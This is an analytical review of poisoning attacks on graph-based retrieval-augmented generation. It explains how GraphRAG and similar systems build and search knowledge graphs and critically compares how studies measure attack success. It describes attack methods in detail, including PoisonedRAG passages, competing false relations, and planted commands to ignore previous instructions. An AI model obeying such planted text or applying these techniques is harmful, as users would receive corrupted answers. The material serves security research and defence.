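# Poisoning knowledge graphs used in graph-based retrieval-augmented generation

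## How a knowledge graph is built from text and used to answer questions

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using documents outside its training data. A retriever searches the documents for material relevant to the question, and the software adds that material to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. The simplest systems store this material as plain text. Others, most of them called GraphRAG, also keep a knowledge graph, which is a network of people, places and things and the relations between them. Because the answers depend on the stored material, an attacker can change them by adding false material to the documents or the graph, which researchers call poisoning. How much one false item affects the answers depends on how the system stores evidence and selects it for each question.

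### Flat retrieval

Ordinary RAG first cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of a thousand or so numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The same model converts the question into a vector q, and the system scores every passage vector d by the cosine of the angle between the two, q·d / (|q| |d|). The highest-scoring passages go into the prompt. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), the Microsoft paper that introduced GraphRAG, calls this vector RAG. It is also called flat retrieval, because nothing links the passages to one another.

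The baseline RAG system in *ConRAG* (2026) stores each document whole as a vector of 1,536 numbers, fetches the ten documents nearest to the question, and passes their titles and texts as a numbered list to OpenAI's GPT-4o. No language model has to process the documents beforehand, so indexing takes little computation. Many RAG systems still work this way, according to *LiteSemRAG* (2026).

Flat retrieval scores each passage separately against the question. This works when one passage holds the answer, but it tends to fail when the answer takes two passages and only one of them resembles the question. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a strong embedding model searched for passages on which county Erik Hort's birthplace belongs to. It ranked the passage on Erik Hort first, followed by Horton Park in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and then Hertfordshire,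 presumably because the names look alike. The passage on Montebello, New York, his birthplace, was not in the top three. *Beyond Vector Similarity* (2026) describes the general pattern as evidence spread over several chunks, with no single chunk naming all the entities that the answer needs. A system that searches several times can avoid this failure, since the second search can use a name found in the first.

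### Triples, hops and the Varlo Bridge

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. An entity is a person, place, organisation or other named thing, and a relation links one entity to another. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a graph as a set of entities E, a set of relations R and a set of triples T, where T is a subset of E × R × E.

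A hop is one step along a relation from an entity to its neighbour. Several hops in a row form a reasoning path, such as Cardiff → located in → Wales → contained in → United Kingdom. The sequence of relations without the entities, here (located in, contained in), is a relation path, which a system can look for elsewhere in the graph.

Take a fictional archive about a fictional bridge. One page names Ana Reyl as the designer of the Varlo Bridge. A short biography, which does not mention the bridge, records that Reyl studied in Porto. A page on lighthouses credits her with the Osk Lighthouse. Some dozens of other pages deal with the bridge's tolls, repairs and traffic. Three triples matter:

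- (Varlo Bridge, designed by, Ana Reyl)
- (Ana Reyl, studied in, Porto)
- (Ana Reyl, built, Osk Lighthouse)

Question A is where the bridge's designer studied, and question B is what else the designer built. Neither includes the designer's name, Ana Reyl, so each takes two hops, the first along the "designed by" link. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call two questions related when the parts of the graph that answer them share at least one relation. Questions A and B are related because they share the "designed by" link, and a mistake in that link would spoil both answers.

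### From documents to a graph

Some knowledge graphs, such as Freebase and Wikidata, are curated and exist before any question-answering system uses them. Others are built from documents by a language model, and Microsoft's GraphRAG is the standard example. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GraphRAG's indexing as a chain of functions. Each chunk of text cᵢ yields a small graph Gᵢ = extract(cᵢ), and the union of these small graphs is the full graph G. A clustering algorithm then splits G into communities C₁ to Cₖ, and a language model writes a summary Sⱼ of each community Cⱼ.

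Longer chunks need fewer calls to the language model, but Edge and colleagues warn that the model misses more of the information near the start of each chunk. *Indexing Dataflow*, part of Microsoft's documentation for the software, reports good experience with chunks of 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) when a follow-up pass looks for anything the first one missed.

For extraction, the software prompts a language model to list the entities in a chunk, each with a name, type and short description, and the relations between them, each with a source, target and description. Edge and colleagues class extraction as a form of summarising because the model can describe a relation in a way that no sentence of the text does. In their example, a made-up news item about the chipmaker NeoChip, Quantum Systems acquired the formerly private company in 2016 and NeoChip's shares have just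 begun trading. The extracted relation is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. An optional step, off by default, also collects dated claims about the entities.

The software then merges the small graphs into one. It combines entities that have the same name and type, and relations that have the same source and target. Each merged item starts with a list of descriptions, one from each place it occurred, and a language model condenses the list into a single description. In the Varlo archive, the Ana Reyl of the bridge page and the Ana Reyl of the biography become one node with a description such as "engineer who designed the Varlo Bridge and studied in Porto". Merging lets the system connect facts from different documents when it answers a question.

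The graph depends on how names are matched. Edge and colleagues matched entities by exact spelling, so "A. Reyl" on one page would get a separate node from "Ana Reyl". They consider GraphRAG generally resilient to such duplicates, since duplicates usually fall into the same community and its summary then covers both. The shared summary helps less with a two-hop question, where the link from the bridge might end at one Reyl node and the link to Porto might start from the other. Wen and colleagues stress that pronouns and phrases like "the engineer" matter as much as spelling. If the biography says "she studied in Porto" some way after giving the name, the triple is correct only if the extracting model links "she" to Ana Reyl.

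Merging also affects how false statements are stored. Claims about the same pair of entities are condensed into one description, whereas a claim that names a different designer for the bridge becomes a separate relation to a separate entity. Repeating a claim has a limited effect because the number of times a relation recurs determines its weight, not an entity's degree, which is the number of links the entity has.

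Once the graph is complete, GraphRAG splits it into communities using the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding groups of closely linked nodes. It applies the algorithm again inside each community until no community can be split further. This produces a hierarchy in which every entity belongs to exactly one community at each level. Ana Reyl, the bridge and the lighthouse would probably share a small community, inside a larger one on the region's public works.

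A language model then writes a report on every community. For the smallest communities, the software ranks relations by the sum of their two entities' degrees. Starting with the highest-ranked, it adds the descriptions of each relation and its entities to the model's prompt until the prompt is full. For larger communities, it substitutes sub-community reports where the full descriptions would not fit. Well-connected entities are therefore the most likely to appear in the reports, and content from low-level reports can pass into higher-level ones.

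Systems generate these reports during indexing, so their text does not appear in any document. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (Park, Le and Cooper, 2026) groups them with two other things generated at that stage, the edges of the hierarchy and the precomputed ranking scores. All three can be called derived structures.

### How local search picks its context

GraphRAG answers specific questions by local search. *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step*, a walkthrough of the source code on the media company Bertelsmann's technology blog, notes that this method is in the software but not in Edge and colleagues' paper.

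Unlike flat retrieval, which starts with passages, local search starts with entities. The system embeds the question, compares it with the embedding of every entity description, and selects up to a set number of the most similar entities. Microsoft's *Local Search* describes these entities as access points into the graph. Their relations, the communities they belong to and the text chunks that mention them become candidates for the prompt. These candidates rarely all fit, so the system has to rank them.

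Relations with both ends among the selected entities come first, followed by those with only one end selected if there is room. Liang and colleagues describe each group as ordered by the degree of the end entities, but Bertelsmann found in the code that relations with one end selected are ranked first by how many links the outside entity has to the selected ones, with combined degree used to settle ties. The ranking ignores relation weight by default, so repeating a fact ten times does not raise its rank, although adding ten links to different entities raises it considerably.

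According to Liang and colleagues, communities are chosen by how many selected entities they contain. Bertelsmann's reading of the code is that they are chosen by the number of distinct text chunks in which their selected entities appear, with ties broken by an importance score from the language model. The two rules should mostly favour the same communities, though an entity that appears in many chunks counts for more under the second.

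Local search puts text chunks in the same order as the entities they mention, so a chunk about the entity closest to the question goes first even if it contributed few relations. Text chunks get half of the default budget of 12,000 tokens, and community reports get a tenth. The software drops any report that does not fit whole. Entity and relation descriptions share the remaining 4,800 tokens. Local search therefore still passes on a lot of original text, and the graph is mainly used to select it.

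In the Varlo archive, suppose the bridge has three links: to Ana Reyl, to the river it crosses and to the company that collects the tolls. Reyl also has three, to the bridge, Porto and the Osk Lighthouse, and every other entity has one. Suppose the system selects only Varlo Bridge and Ana Reyl for question A. The question does not name Reyl, but the system selects her because her description mentions the bridge, its design and her studies. The "designed by" relation has both ends selected and a combined degree of six, so it ranks first. The other four relations, including "studied in", each have one end selected and a combined degree of four. All five relations fit because the graph is so small. If the bridge had hundreds of links to entities that have many links themselves, "studied in" might be cut from the list, unless the system had also selected Porto, which would move the relation into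 the first group.

Flat retrieval with ten slots, on the same archive, would probably fill them with pages about the bridge.

| Handed to the model for question A | Flat retrieval | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | The page naming Reyl as designer, plus pages on tolls, repairs and traffic | The page naming Reyl as designer and her biography, plus other pages on the bridge |
| Entity descriptions | None | Varlo Bridge; Ana Reyl, including her studies in Porto |
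| Relations | None | Bridge designed by Reyl; Reyl studied in Porto; the three others |
| Summary | None | The report on the community around Reyl and her works |

The flat prompt contains the designer's name but not the city. The biography might be included if the archive were smaller or there were more slots. The local prompt mentions Porto several times: in the biography, in Reyl's description, in the relation, and perhaps also in the report. All of these mentions come from one sentence in one document.

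### Global search

Some questions concern the whole collection, such as what its main themes are. A few passages or entities can't answer these, so global search uses the community summaries. The software shuffles the summaries from one level of the hierarchy and divides them into batches. For each batch, the language model drafts a partial answer and gives it a helpfulness score from 0 to 100. The software discards answers that score zero, sorts the rest by score, and adds them to a new prompt until it reaches the limit. The model then uses this prompt to write the final answer. Edge and colleagues tested the method on two collections in the range of a million tokens. A language model judged its answers more comprehensive and more varied than those of flat retrieval, but there were no correct answers to check them against.

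A global search does not use relations or original passages directly. When asked who shaped the region's public works, the system would mention Ana Reyl only if the community summaries did. An error in a summary can affect the answer to every global question that uses that summary.

### LightRAG and HippoRAG 2

Two other systems that build graphs from text appear often in the research on poisoning. LightRAG (Guo, Xia and colleagues, *LightRAG*, 2025) extracts and merges entities and relations much as GraphRAG does but, as *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) notes, forms no communities. For each question, a language model produces specific keywords, such as "Varlo Bridge", and broad ones, such as "engineering education". The system matches the specific keywords against entities and the broad ones against relations, which carry thematic keys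 for this purpose. It then adds the neighbours one hop away. New documents go through the same extraction, and the software adds their nodes and edges to the existing graph without rebuilding it.

HippoRAG 2, the system in Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' paper, uses its graph to rank passages. The graph's nodes are passages and the phrases that occur in triples, and each passage is linked to the phrases extracted from it. Extra edges connect phrases whose embeddings are nearly the same, so "A. Reyl" and "Ana Reyl" would probably be linked. The system matches the question against whole triples, keeps the five best, and has a language model remove the irrelevant ones. The Personalized PageRank algorithm then starts mainly from the phrases in the remaining triples, but also from every passage, with a much smaller weight.

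Personalized PageRank scores each node by how often a random walker would visit it. The walker follows links at random and occasionally jumps back to a starting point. The scores r satisfy r = (1 − d)s + dMr, where s spreads the walker over the starting points, M divides each node's score among its neighbours, and d is the chance of following a link at each step. For question A, the walk would begin around the bridge and Reyl and soon reach the biography. The highest-scoring passages go to the model. On the question about Erik Hort, this method did put Montebello in the top three.

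Using a graph does not always improve answers. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared flat and graph-based retrieval systems on seven question sets, using the same language model to write the answers. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The best flat retriever averaged 57.0, HippoRAG 2 59.8 and Microsoft's GraphRAG 49.6. Most of the questions have short factual answers, whereas GraphRAG's summaries are meant for broad questions, so its score is weak evidence of how well it handles those. The results do show that systems called "graph-based" can behave very differently.

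### Retrieval from curated graphs

When the knowledge graph already exists, the system skips indexing and only has to find the right triples. Zhao and colleagues describe four such systems, two that retrieve paths and two that retrieve subgraphs.

RoG retrieves paths using a language model tuned on the graph. From the wording of question A, this model would propose a relation path such as (designed by, studied in). The system then looks for chains of triples that fit the pattern, starting from the Varlo Bridge, and finds the one that runs through Ana Reyl to Porto. GCR first collects every path up to a fixed length from the entity in the question and stores them in a prefix tree, which groups sequences by their shared beginnings. A small language model then generates paths and candidate answers, with the tree limiting the paths to those that exist in the graph. A larger general-purpose model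 gives the final answer.

G-retriever and SubgraphRAG return part of the graph around the topic. G-retriever finds the entities and relations whose embeddings are closest to the question and joins them into a connected subgraph, with a penalty on each edge to keep it small. A neural network compresses the subgraph into a vector, which goes to the language model along with the question. SubgraphRAG scores each triple separately with a small neural network that takes in the question, the triple, and the triple's distance and direction from the entities in the question. The highest-scoring triples go into the prompt as text. For question A, these would include "designed by" and "studied in", probably along with other triples near the bridge. The prompt would not include the bridge page or Reyl's biography, because a curated graph of this kind provides triples without text passages.

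## What an attacker can change, and how the harm is measured

Researchers have studied attackers who can add documents to a graph-based system, edit documents it already uses, insert triples into its graph, or alter its derived structures. These kinds of access differ in who could plausibly have them and in how much the attacker needs to know.

### Four kinds of access

Adding documents requires the least privilege. Some systems build their collections by crawling the web, and *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who posts false text where a crawler is likely to find it, such as Wikipedia. This attacker can also question the system and read its answers, like any user. Liang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who knows which questions to spoil and has a language model to write the false text, but has to guess from the questions which entities and relations the graph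 contains. In some experiments, they gave the attacker the relevant part of the graph.

Private collections are also exposed if they draw on many sources. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes attacks on a LightRAG system built on UK building guidance. The government updates this guidance through amendments, so a forged amendment could plausibly enter the collection along with the real ones.

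Some AI agents keep a graph of what they have learned from earlier interactions. Even a user with no right to add documents or edit the graph can feed such an agent a false statement that ends up in its memory. *ShadowMerge* (2026) adapts GRAGPoison, an attack by Liang and colleagues, to this setting. One planted memory contains a competing relation, a false relation that starts from the same entity as a true one but leads to a different entity. Up to three more contain supporting relations, which raise the competing relation's rank.

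Wen and colleagues study an attacker who adds no documents but changes a few words in trusted ones, such as a Wikipedia article. Anyone with an account on an open wiki could do this, as could an employee who maintains a shared document. To damage the graph as a whole, the attacker only needs to know that the system builds a graph from text. Changing the answer to a particular question is harder. Wen and colleagues say that this attacker has no access to the graph either, but their method picks passages by scoring each community on the target entity's centrality and the summary's length, both of which come from the graph. An attacker with all the documents could build a substitute graph, though a language model might not extract the same relations twice. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because, in their view, it requires seeing inside the database.

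Inserting triples is realistic for curated graphs that the public can edit, such as Wikidata. The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' study sees the whole graph and knows the question, but not the correct answer, the retriever or the language model. The attacker inserts triples but doesn't delete any, because many graphs require extra permissions for deletion. The inserted triples use only entities and relations already in the graph, because new ones might attract attention. The attacker can insert at most 20 triples per question, and the piece of graph around each question averages about 4,200. Zhao and colleagues wrote the triples directly into prepared pieces of Freebase, so they did not test whether Wikidata's editors would have removed them.

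Altering derived structures requires write access to the system's own storage. Park and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be an insider or someone who has compromised the interface to the graph database. They point out that common systems keep summaries in plain files and scores in unprotected caches, with no separate check for tampering. Their attacker can query the graph but cannot read the source documents or rerun the indexing. The attacker also has a representative sample of users' questions, which is plausible in a company where analysts ask similar things every week. Park and colleagues concede that not every deployment would give an attacker this write access.

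Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, sort attackers differently. Their weakest attacker sees only how the system ranks passages. A stronger one also has the retriever's gradients, which show how a change of wording would change the ranking. Both use this information to reword the question so that relevant passages rank lower. The strongest can also delete triples from the evidence assembled for that question. All three make answers worse, but none of them changes the documents or the full graph, so unlike poisoning, they leave no false information that could affect later users' questions.

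### Poisoning or breaking in

Suppose an administrator of the Varlo archive changes the bridge's designer in the graph database. This could be called either poisoning or a break-in. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) defines data poisoning as a malicious actor deliberately injecting corrupted data into a model's training set or knowledge base to manipulate its behaviour. The definition does not mention how the actor got in, so the administrator's change counts as poisoning if it was made with that malicious intent. The paper also proposes that owners adulterate their own graphs to make stolen copies useless to thieves, and it distinguishes this from poisoning partly by its objective.

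One objection is that an attacker with write access to the database could simply rewrite every relation or delete the graph, and the damage would reflect the archive's access controls rather than a weakness in graph-based retrieval. Park and colleagues reply that write access alone is insufficient, because the attacker still has to work out which few structures to corrupt to spoil the most questions. But only an attacker who wants to change very little, presumably to avoid being noticed, has to solve that problem.

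Poisoning seems best described as one of the things an attacker can do with the access gained from a break-in. The distinction matters when comparing results, because a 90% success rate is much less alarming if the attacker already controls the database than if they have only posted a web page. The same applies to inserting triples, which takes only an account if the graph is Wikidata but a break-in or a dishonest employee if it belongs to a company.

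### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want the system to give one chosen wrong answer, for example that Ana Reyl studied in a particular city other than Porto. Another may accept any wrong answer to that question. Others may want to make the archive's answers unreliable in general.

Every chosen false answer is also a wrong answer, so the success rate for chosen answers should be no higher than the rate for any wrong answer on the same responses, and usually lower. This raises a doubt about one of Liang and colleagues' comparisons. They tested PoisonedRAG, a standard attack on flat retrieval that plants separate passages for each question, each containing the question and a false answer. Its success rates against GraphRAG on their four question sets are 57.6%, 59.3%, 58.9% and 68.4% for any wrong answer, and exactly the same for the chosen answer. That would mean every wrong answer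 GraphRAG gave to the attacked questions was the one the attacker chose. More likely, they used one set of scores in both places.

An attacker who targets a few questions would usually prefer everything else to keep working, so that nobody investigates. Researchers check this on questions that the attacker did not target. Liang and colleagues found that the attack did not change the answers to such questions. A study by He found accuracy four percentage points lower, a difference too small to rule out chance.

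### Three attack success rates

Most studies report an attack success rate, but they count different things as success. Suppose there are N attacked questions. For each one, let y be the correct answer, y* the attacker's answer, and ŷ₀ and ŷ the system's answers before and after the attack. The three versions are:

- Any wrong answer: the share of the N questions for which ŷ ≠ y. Liang and colleagues use this for their main results.
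- The attacker's answer: the share for which ŷ = y*. Chen and colleagues use this, with GPT-4o judging whether the response supports the attacker's answer.
- A correct answer turned wrong: the share for which ŷ₀ = y but ŷ ≠ y. Park and colleagues use this.

Chen and colleagues also report a conditional success rate, which is the share of the system's originally correct answers that the attack changes to the attacker's answer.

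Suppose a system gets 20 of 100 questions wrong without an attack. If any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, an attacker who does nothing scores 20%. Now suppose an attack turns 32 of the 80 correct answers wrong, 24 of them to the attacker's answer and 8 to something else. The 20 questions that were wrong before the attack stay wrong, but 10 of them now get the attacker's answer.

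| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 20 of 100 = 20% | 52 of 100 = 52% |
| The attacker's answer | 0% | 34 of 100 = 34% |
| Correct answer turned wrong, out of all questions | 0% | 32 of 100 = 32% |
| Correct answer turned wrong, out of those correct before | 0% | 32 of 80 = 40% |
| Conditional success rate | 0% | 24 of 80 = 30% |

(The zeros assume that the system never gives the attacker's answer by accident and that its answers don't vary from one run to the next.) A paper could therefore report anything from 30% to 52% for the same attack.

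In tests by Zhao and colleagues, RoG, which retrieves paths from a curated graph, gave a wrong top answer to about 20% of the questions in WebQSP before any attack, and to 43% in the harder set CWQ. To separate these errors from the effects of an attack, the researchers assign each question five false answers in advance and measure how often those answers appear.

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the definition of success. Park and colleagues' formula divides by the number of target questions, and they sampled 1,000 questions from each of two sets. But they report success rates such as 94.44% and 91.69%, and a percentage calculated from 1,000 questions can have at most one decimal place. They must have used a different denominator, probably the number of questions answered correctly before the attack. If so, their rates are conditional on a correct original answer, and the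 attack spoiled a smaller share of all questions.

Some answers are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so He scored the same answers in two ways. Strict success requires that the correct value is missing, the attacker's value is present and the system has not refused to answer. Disruption requires only that the correct value is missing. With five planted passages per question, disruption was about 60% and strict success was between 22% and 27%. Without an attack, strict success was 0 out of 450, although about 10% of the system's answers were not fully correct.

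Refusals widen the gap between the two measures. A refusal does not contain the correct value, so it counts as disruption, but it can never count as strict success. In He's tests, turning on a set of defences that made the system refuse most questions cut strict success from 16% to zero but raised disruption from 53% to 88%. A low success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how often the system refused.

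The strict measure can also miss real harm. In one test of three forged amendments, all 18 answers presented the false value as the current rule. None counted as a successful attack, because they also mentioned the true value as the old rule. A builder who followed such an answer would use the wrong number.

Questions with several correct answers cause a similar problem. About half of the WebQSP questions have more than one. An exact match requires the system to return all of them and nothing else, so adding one false answer to a complete list spoils the match. Under Zhao and colleagues' attack, RoG's exact matches fell from 46% of questions to 9%, but the share of questions for which it returned at least one correct answer fell only from 86% to 76%.

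### Poison text and reach

Two attacks with the same success rate can require different amounts of planted or altered text. Liang and colleagues divide the total number of tokens in the planted text by the number of target questions. The study by He instead fixes the number of planted passages per question at one, three or five. Wen and colleagues count the words they changed. In one book of 94,496 words, they changed 155 words on average, and their best-known figure, 48, is the minimum.

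Reach per injection is the number of questions affected by one injected or altered item. PoisonedRAG's reach is 1 by design, since it writes separate text for each question. A false relation that several questions share can affect the answers to all of them, and Liang and colleagues report a reach of 2.3 to 3.4 questions per relation for GRAGPoison. In the Varlo archive, a passage written to give a false answer to question A would have a reach of 1, whereas a competing "designed by" relation could have a reach of 2.

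High reach does not mean that the attack needs much less text. On the MuSiQue questions, GRAGPoison reached 3.4 questions per relation with about 122 tokens per question, which implies over 400 tokens for each relation. PoisonedRAG used 148 tokens per question. Across the four question sets, with GPT-4o writing the poison, GRAGPoison saved between 16% and 32% of the text. (The introduction of the paper says 68% less, which looks like a slip for 68% as much.)

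Reach also depends on what counts as one item. Zhao and colleagues planted 20 triples per question, or a twentieth of a question per triple. Each question had its own piece of graph, so a triple planted for one question could not have affected another. Park and colleagues divide the number of questions whose answers changed by the number of derived structures they altered, and report ratios between 3.41 and 6.00. In one test they altered 300 structures and report a ratio of 4.57, which implies 1,371 affected questions, but they had sampled only 1,000. Two of the other three ratios also imply more affected questions than there were questions. They may have counted a question once for every altered structure that affected it, but then the ratio isn't the number of distinct questions affected per change.

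### Three meanings of "amplify"

Researchers sometimes say that a graph amplifies poisoning, and they can mean at least three things by it.

Testing whether the same text does more harm in a graph-based system than in flat retrieval requires planting identical text in both. When Liang and colleagues did this with PoisonedRAG, its success rate on MuSiQue was 88.4% against flat retrieval and 57.6% against GraphRAG, so by this measure the graph weakened the attack.

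Amplification can also mean that an attack reaches several questions at once. GRAGPoison does this, but without much extra harm per question. Its success rates against GraphRAG were 89.2% on MuSiQue and 96.4% on the cyber-security questions, compared with 88.4% and 97.4% for PoisonedRAG against flat retrieval. On the other two question sets, GRAGPoison was about five or six points ahead. The comparison is rough because the planted texts differed. In He's comparison within a single LightRAG system, planted passages succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and false relations on 22. But He allowed five passages per question for both attacks, so the false relations could not gain from reaching several questions at once.

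The third meaning is that a small change to the text makes a large change to the graph. Wen and colleagues measure this by edge retention, the share of the original relations that remain, and by Jaccard similarity, the number of relations common to both graphs divided by the number that appear in either. After they changed 60 words in a text of 134,072, GraphRAG extracted 390 relations instead of 379, but edge retention was 0.28 and Jaccard similarity was 0.16. Some of this change may not come from the edits, since a language model can extract different relations from the same text on different runs. A second graph built from the unedited text would show how much, but Wen and colleagues compare only one clean graph with one attacked graph.

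An attack's harm may not match how much of the graph it changes. Suppose the Varlo graph has 400 relations and an attacker adds one relation naming a false designer. The Jaccard similarity between the old and new graphs is 400/401, or 0.998, yet questions A and B may both get wrong answers. If the attacker instead rewords dozens of pages about tolls and repairs, half of the relations might change without affecting the answer to either question.

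## Why planted passages lose force when text becomes a graph

Researchers usually test whether a graph changes the effect of poisoned text by taking an attack that works on flat retrieval and trying it on a graph-based system. The attack is nearly always PoisonedRAG (2024). It generally does less harm to graph-based systems than to flat ones, though its reported success rates on graph-based systems range from about 11% to 86%. Most explanations of why it does less harm have little direct evidence.

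### How PoisonedRAG works

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) reasoned that the retriever must select a planted passage and the language model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. They write a separate part of the passage for each condition. To produce the attacker's answer, GPT-4 writes about 30 words that state it as fact. The attacker gives this text alone to a model and rewrites it until the model gives the false answer, which takes two or three attempts on average. To get the passage retrieved, the attacker puts a word-for-word copy of the question in front, because no other text is more similar to the question. Writing the passage requires no access to the documents, the retriever or the model under attack.

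To attack question A, for instance, the attacker would join the question about where the bridge's designer studied to a short text that names Ghent instead of Porto.

Zou and colleagues planted five such passages for each question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The retriever passed the five texts most similar to the question to Google's PaLM 2, a leading model in 2023. The attacker's false answer appeared somewhere in PaLM 2's response to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO.

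These rates depend a lot on the number of planted texts. With five planted texts and five places in the prompt, the planted texts took 96% of the places on Natural Questions and all of them on HotpotQA, so the prompt rarely included a true passage to contradict them. Without the copied question, the planted texts took 48% of the places on Natural Questions and success fell to 69%, but leaving it out made no difference on HotpotQA.

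### What happens to the claim inside a graph

When a system builds a graph from text, a planted passage goes through several steps before it can affect the answer, and the attack could fail at any of them. According to Liang and colleagues, the model may leave out the false claim during extraction, and if it finds the true and false statements in the same chunk, it tends to write an accurate description. Chen and colleagues add that the question copied into the planted passage yields no complete triple. The copy also no longer helps the passage match the user's question, because local search compares that question with entity descriptions rather than passages.

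Neither group counted how many planted claims became relations in the graph. The idea that the model corrects false claims also assumes that the true statement appears nearby in the text. An attacker's web page would usually enter the collection as a separate document, so the extracting model would read about Ghent without the biography that mentions Porto. Merging entities would not resolve the conflict either, since Ghent and Porto are different entities.

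An experiment by He on building guidance is evidence that extraction does not reliably filter out planted wording. The wording reached the answering model through entity and relation descriptions as well as through text chunks. Every answer cited a planted passage, even when He planted only one per question. The citations are weaker evidence than the descriptions, because He's LightRAG system also fetched passages directly.

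Liang and colleagues also argue that ranking works against planted passages, because local search favours relations whose entities have many links. In their example, the correct path to countering the Stuxnet malware runs through DLL Injection, an attack technique that probably has many links. The planted passage names User Training instead, which they describe as a new entity with few links. The true path should therefore outrank the false one.

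This works only if the true answer has more links than the false one, and in the Varlo archive it does not. Porto has one link, to Ana Reyl. The planted passage would also give Ghent one link, probably to the Varlo Bridge, since the passage does not name Reyl. The bridge would then have four links instead of three, so its relation to Ghent would have a combined degree of five and rank above the relation between Reyl and Porto, whose combined degree is four. If the system also selected Ghent because its description resembles the question, the false relation would move up into the group with both ends selected.

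Liang and colleagues' graphs were sparse too. The one for their geographical questions had 2,744 entities but only 599 relations. Since 599 relations can connect at most 1,198 entities, at least 1,546 had no links, and a planted entity with a single link was better connected than most. The true path may still have had an advantage, because an entity in the middle of a two-hop question must have at least two links, but Liang and colleagues do not report the degrees or ranks of the planted relations. The best sign that links matter is indirect and comes from GRAGPoison, where supporting relations sharply raised the attack's success.

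Chen and colleagues put more weight on communities, arguing that a planted claim has weak ties to the rest of the graph and so ends up in a small, disconnected community that ranks below larger ones. They give no community sizes or ranks for PoisonedRAG's claims. Isolation should matter little in local search, where community reports take up little of the prompt, and much more in global search, which uses only those reports.

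Even in global search, the effect depends on the software. In Microsoft's version, the model reads every summary at one level. The summary of a tiny community about where the bridge's designer studied would answer question A directly, and the model might well rate it highly. To save money, Chen and colleagues used nano-GraphRAG, a simplified open-source version that ranks the communities and uses only the highest-ranked ones, so a small community can be dropped before the model reads its summary. Chen and colleagues say the two approaches perform comparably on small datasets, but that comparison concerns ordinary use, and an attack could affect them differently.

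### Why embedded instructions tend to stay out

Another kind of planted text gives the model a command, such as to ignore its previous instructions. Commands can work on flat retrieval. When Zou and colleagues planted instructions to give a particular false answer to a particular question, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS MARCO.

According to Chen and colleagues, planted commands tend not to enter a graph because they contain no meaningful entities or relations to extract. In GraphRAG, the lack of entities should also keep the original wording out of the prompt, since local search only considers chunks that mention a selected entity. When they tested planted commands on GraphRAG, the commands performed poorly. That result fits their explanation, but they did not check what the extracting model had done with the commands.

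The explanation is most convincing for bare commands. An instruction that mentions the Varlo Bridge, or appears within an ordinary page about it, comes with entities, so local search could pass on the whole chunk, including the instruction. HippoRAG 2 makes every passage a node in its graph, so it can retrieve a passage even if no triples were extracted from it. The extracting model also reads every command during indexing and might follow it. Chen and colleagues' argument does not cover any of these cases.

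### How far success falls

Liang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against flat retrieval and three graph-based systems, using five planted passages per question, each with up to 30 tokens of text. They counted any wrong answer as a successful attack.

| Questions | Flat retrieval | GraphRAG | nano-GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 60.2% | 59.6% |
| Geographical | 71.6% | 59.3% | 62.5% | 61.9% |
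| Medical | 69.5% | 58.9% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 65.7% | 63.2% |

The attack's success rate fell by about 30 percentage points on MuSiQue and the cyber-security questions and by roughly 10 on the other two sets. The rate also depends on which model writes the poisoned text. When the small model Llama 3.1-8B wrote it instead of GPT-4o, the success rate against GraphRAG on the geographical questions was only 34.7%.

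Some of the gap between flat retrieval and the graph-based systems may have existed before the attack. For most of these sets, Liang and colleagues had a language model write the questions from paths in GraphRAG's graph. This should make the questions easy for GraphRAG, whereas flat retrieval often fails on two-hop questions. Each question that flat retrieval got wrong without any poison counts towards the attacker's score, and they do not report how many there were.

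Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a response only if it supports the attacker's answer and contains nothing that conflicts with it. Averaged over three question sets, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 79.8% of questions with flat retrieval, 40.1% with nano-GraphRAG's local search and 10.7% with its global search. On questions the system had answered correctly before the attack, the rates were 78.3%, 31.5% and 8.3%. With LightRAG, the rates were 33.1% in local search and 27.2% in global search.

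The average for HippoRAG 2 was 45.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the resistance of graph-based systems to the model reasoning from restructured material instead of the raw poisoned passages. But HippoRAG 2 gives the model original passages, so its 34-point drop must have another cause, most likely that planted passages rank lower or that true passages appear beside them.

Liang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues share only one question set, MuSiQue, and their results on it are close. Chen and colleagues measured attack success of 84.2% for flat retrieval and 53.6% for local search, both about four points below Liang and colleagues' figures. The bigger drop in Chen and colleagues' average comes mainly from their medical questions, where success fell from 72.2% to 15.2%. Their example medical question asks for the main ways to diagnose rectal cancer and monitor it after treatment, and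 the correct answer lists several tests. A response that mixed correct and incorrect tests would not count as a success under their definition, though it could still mislead a patient.

PoisonedRAG succeeded more often against LightRAG on the simpler questions of HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Its success rates were 55.3% and 58.7%, respectively, in local search and 45.6% and 49.1% in global search. These rates are still far below the 99% and 97% in Zou and colleagues' original tests, but those tests used flat retrieval, a different model and a looser definition of success.

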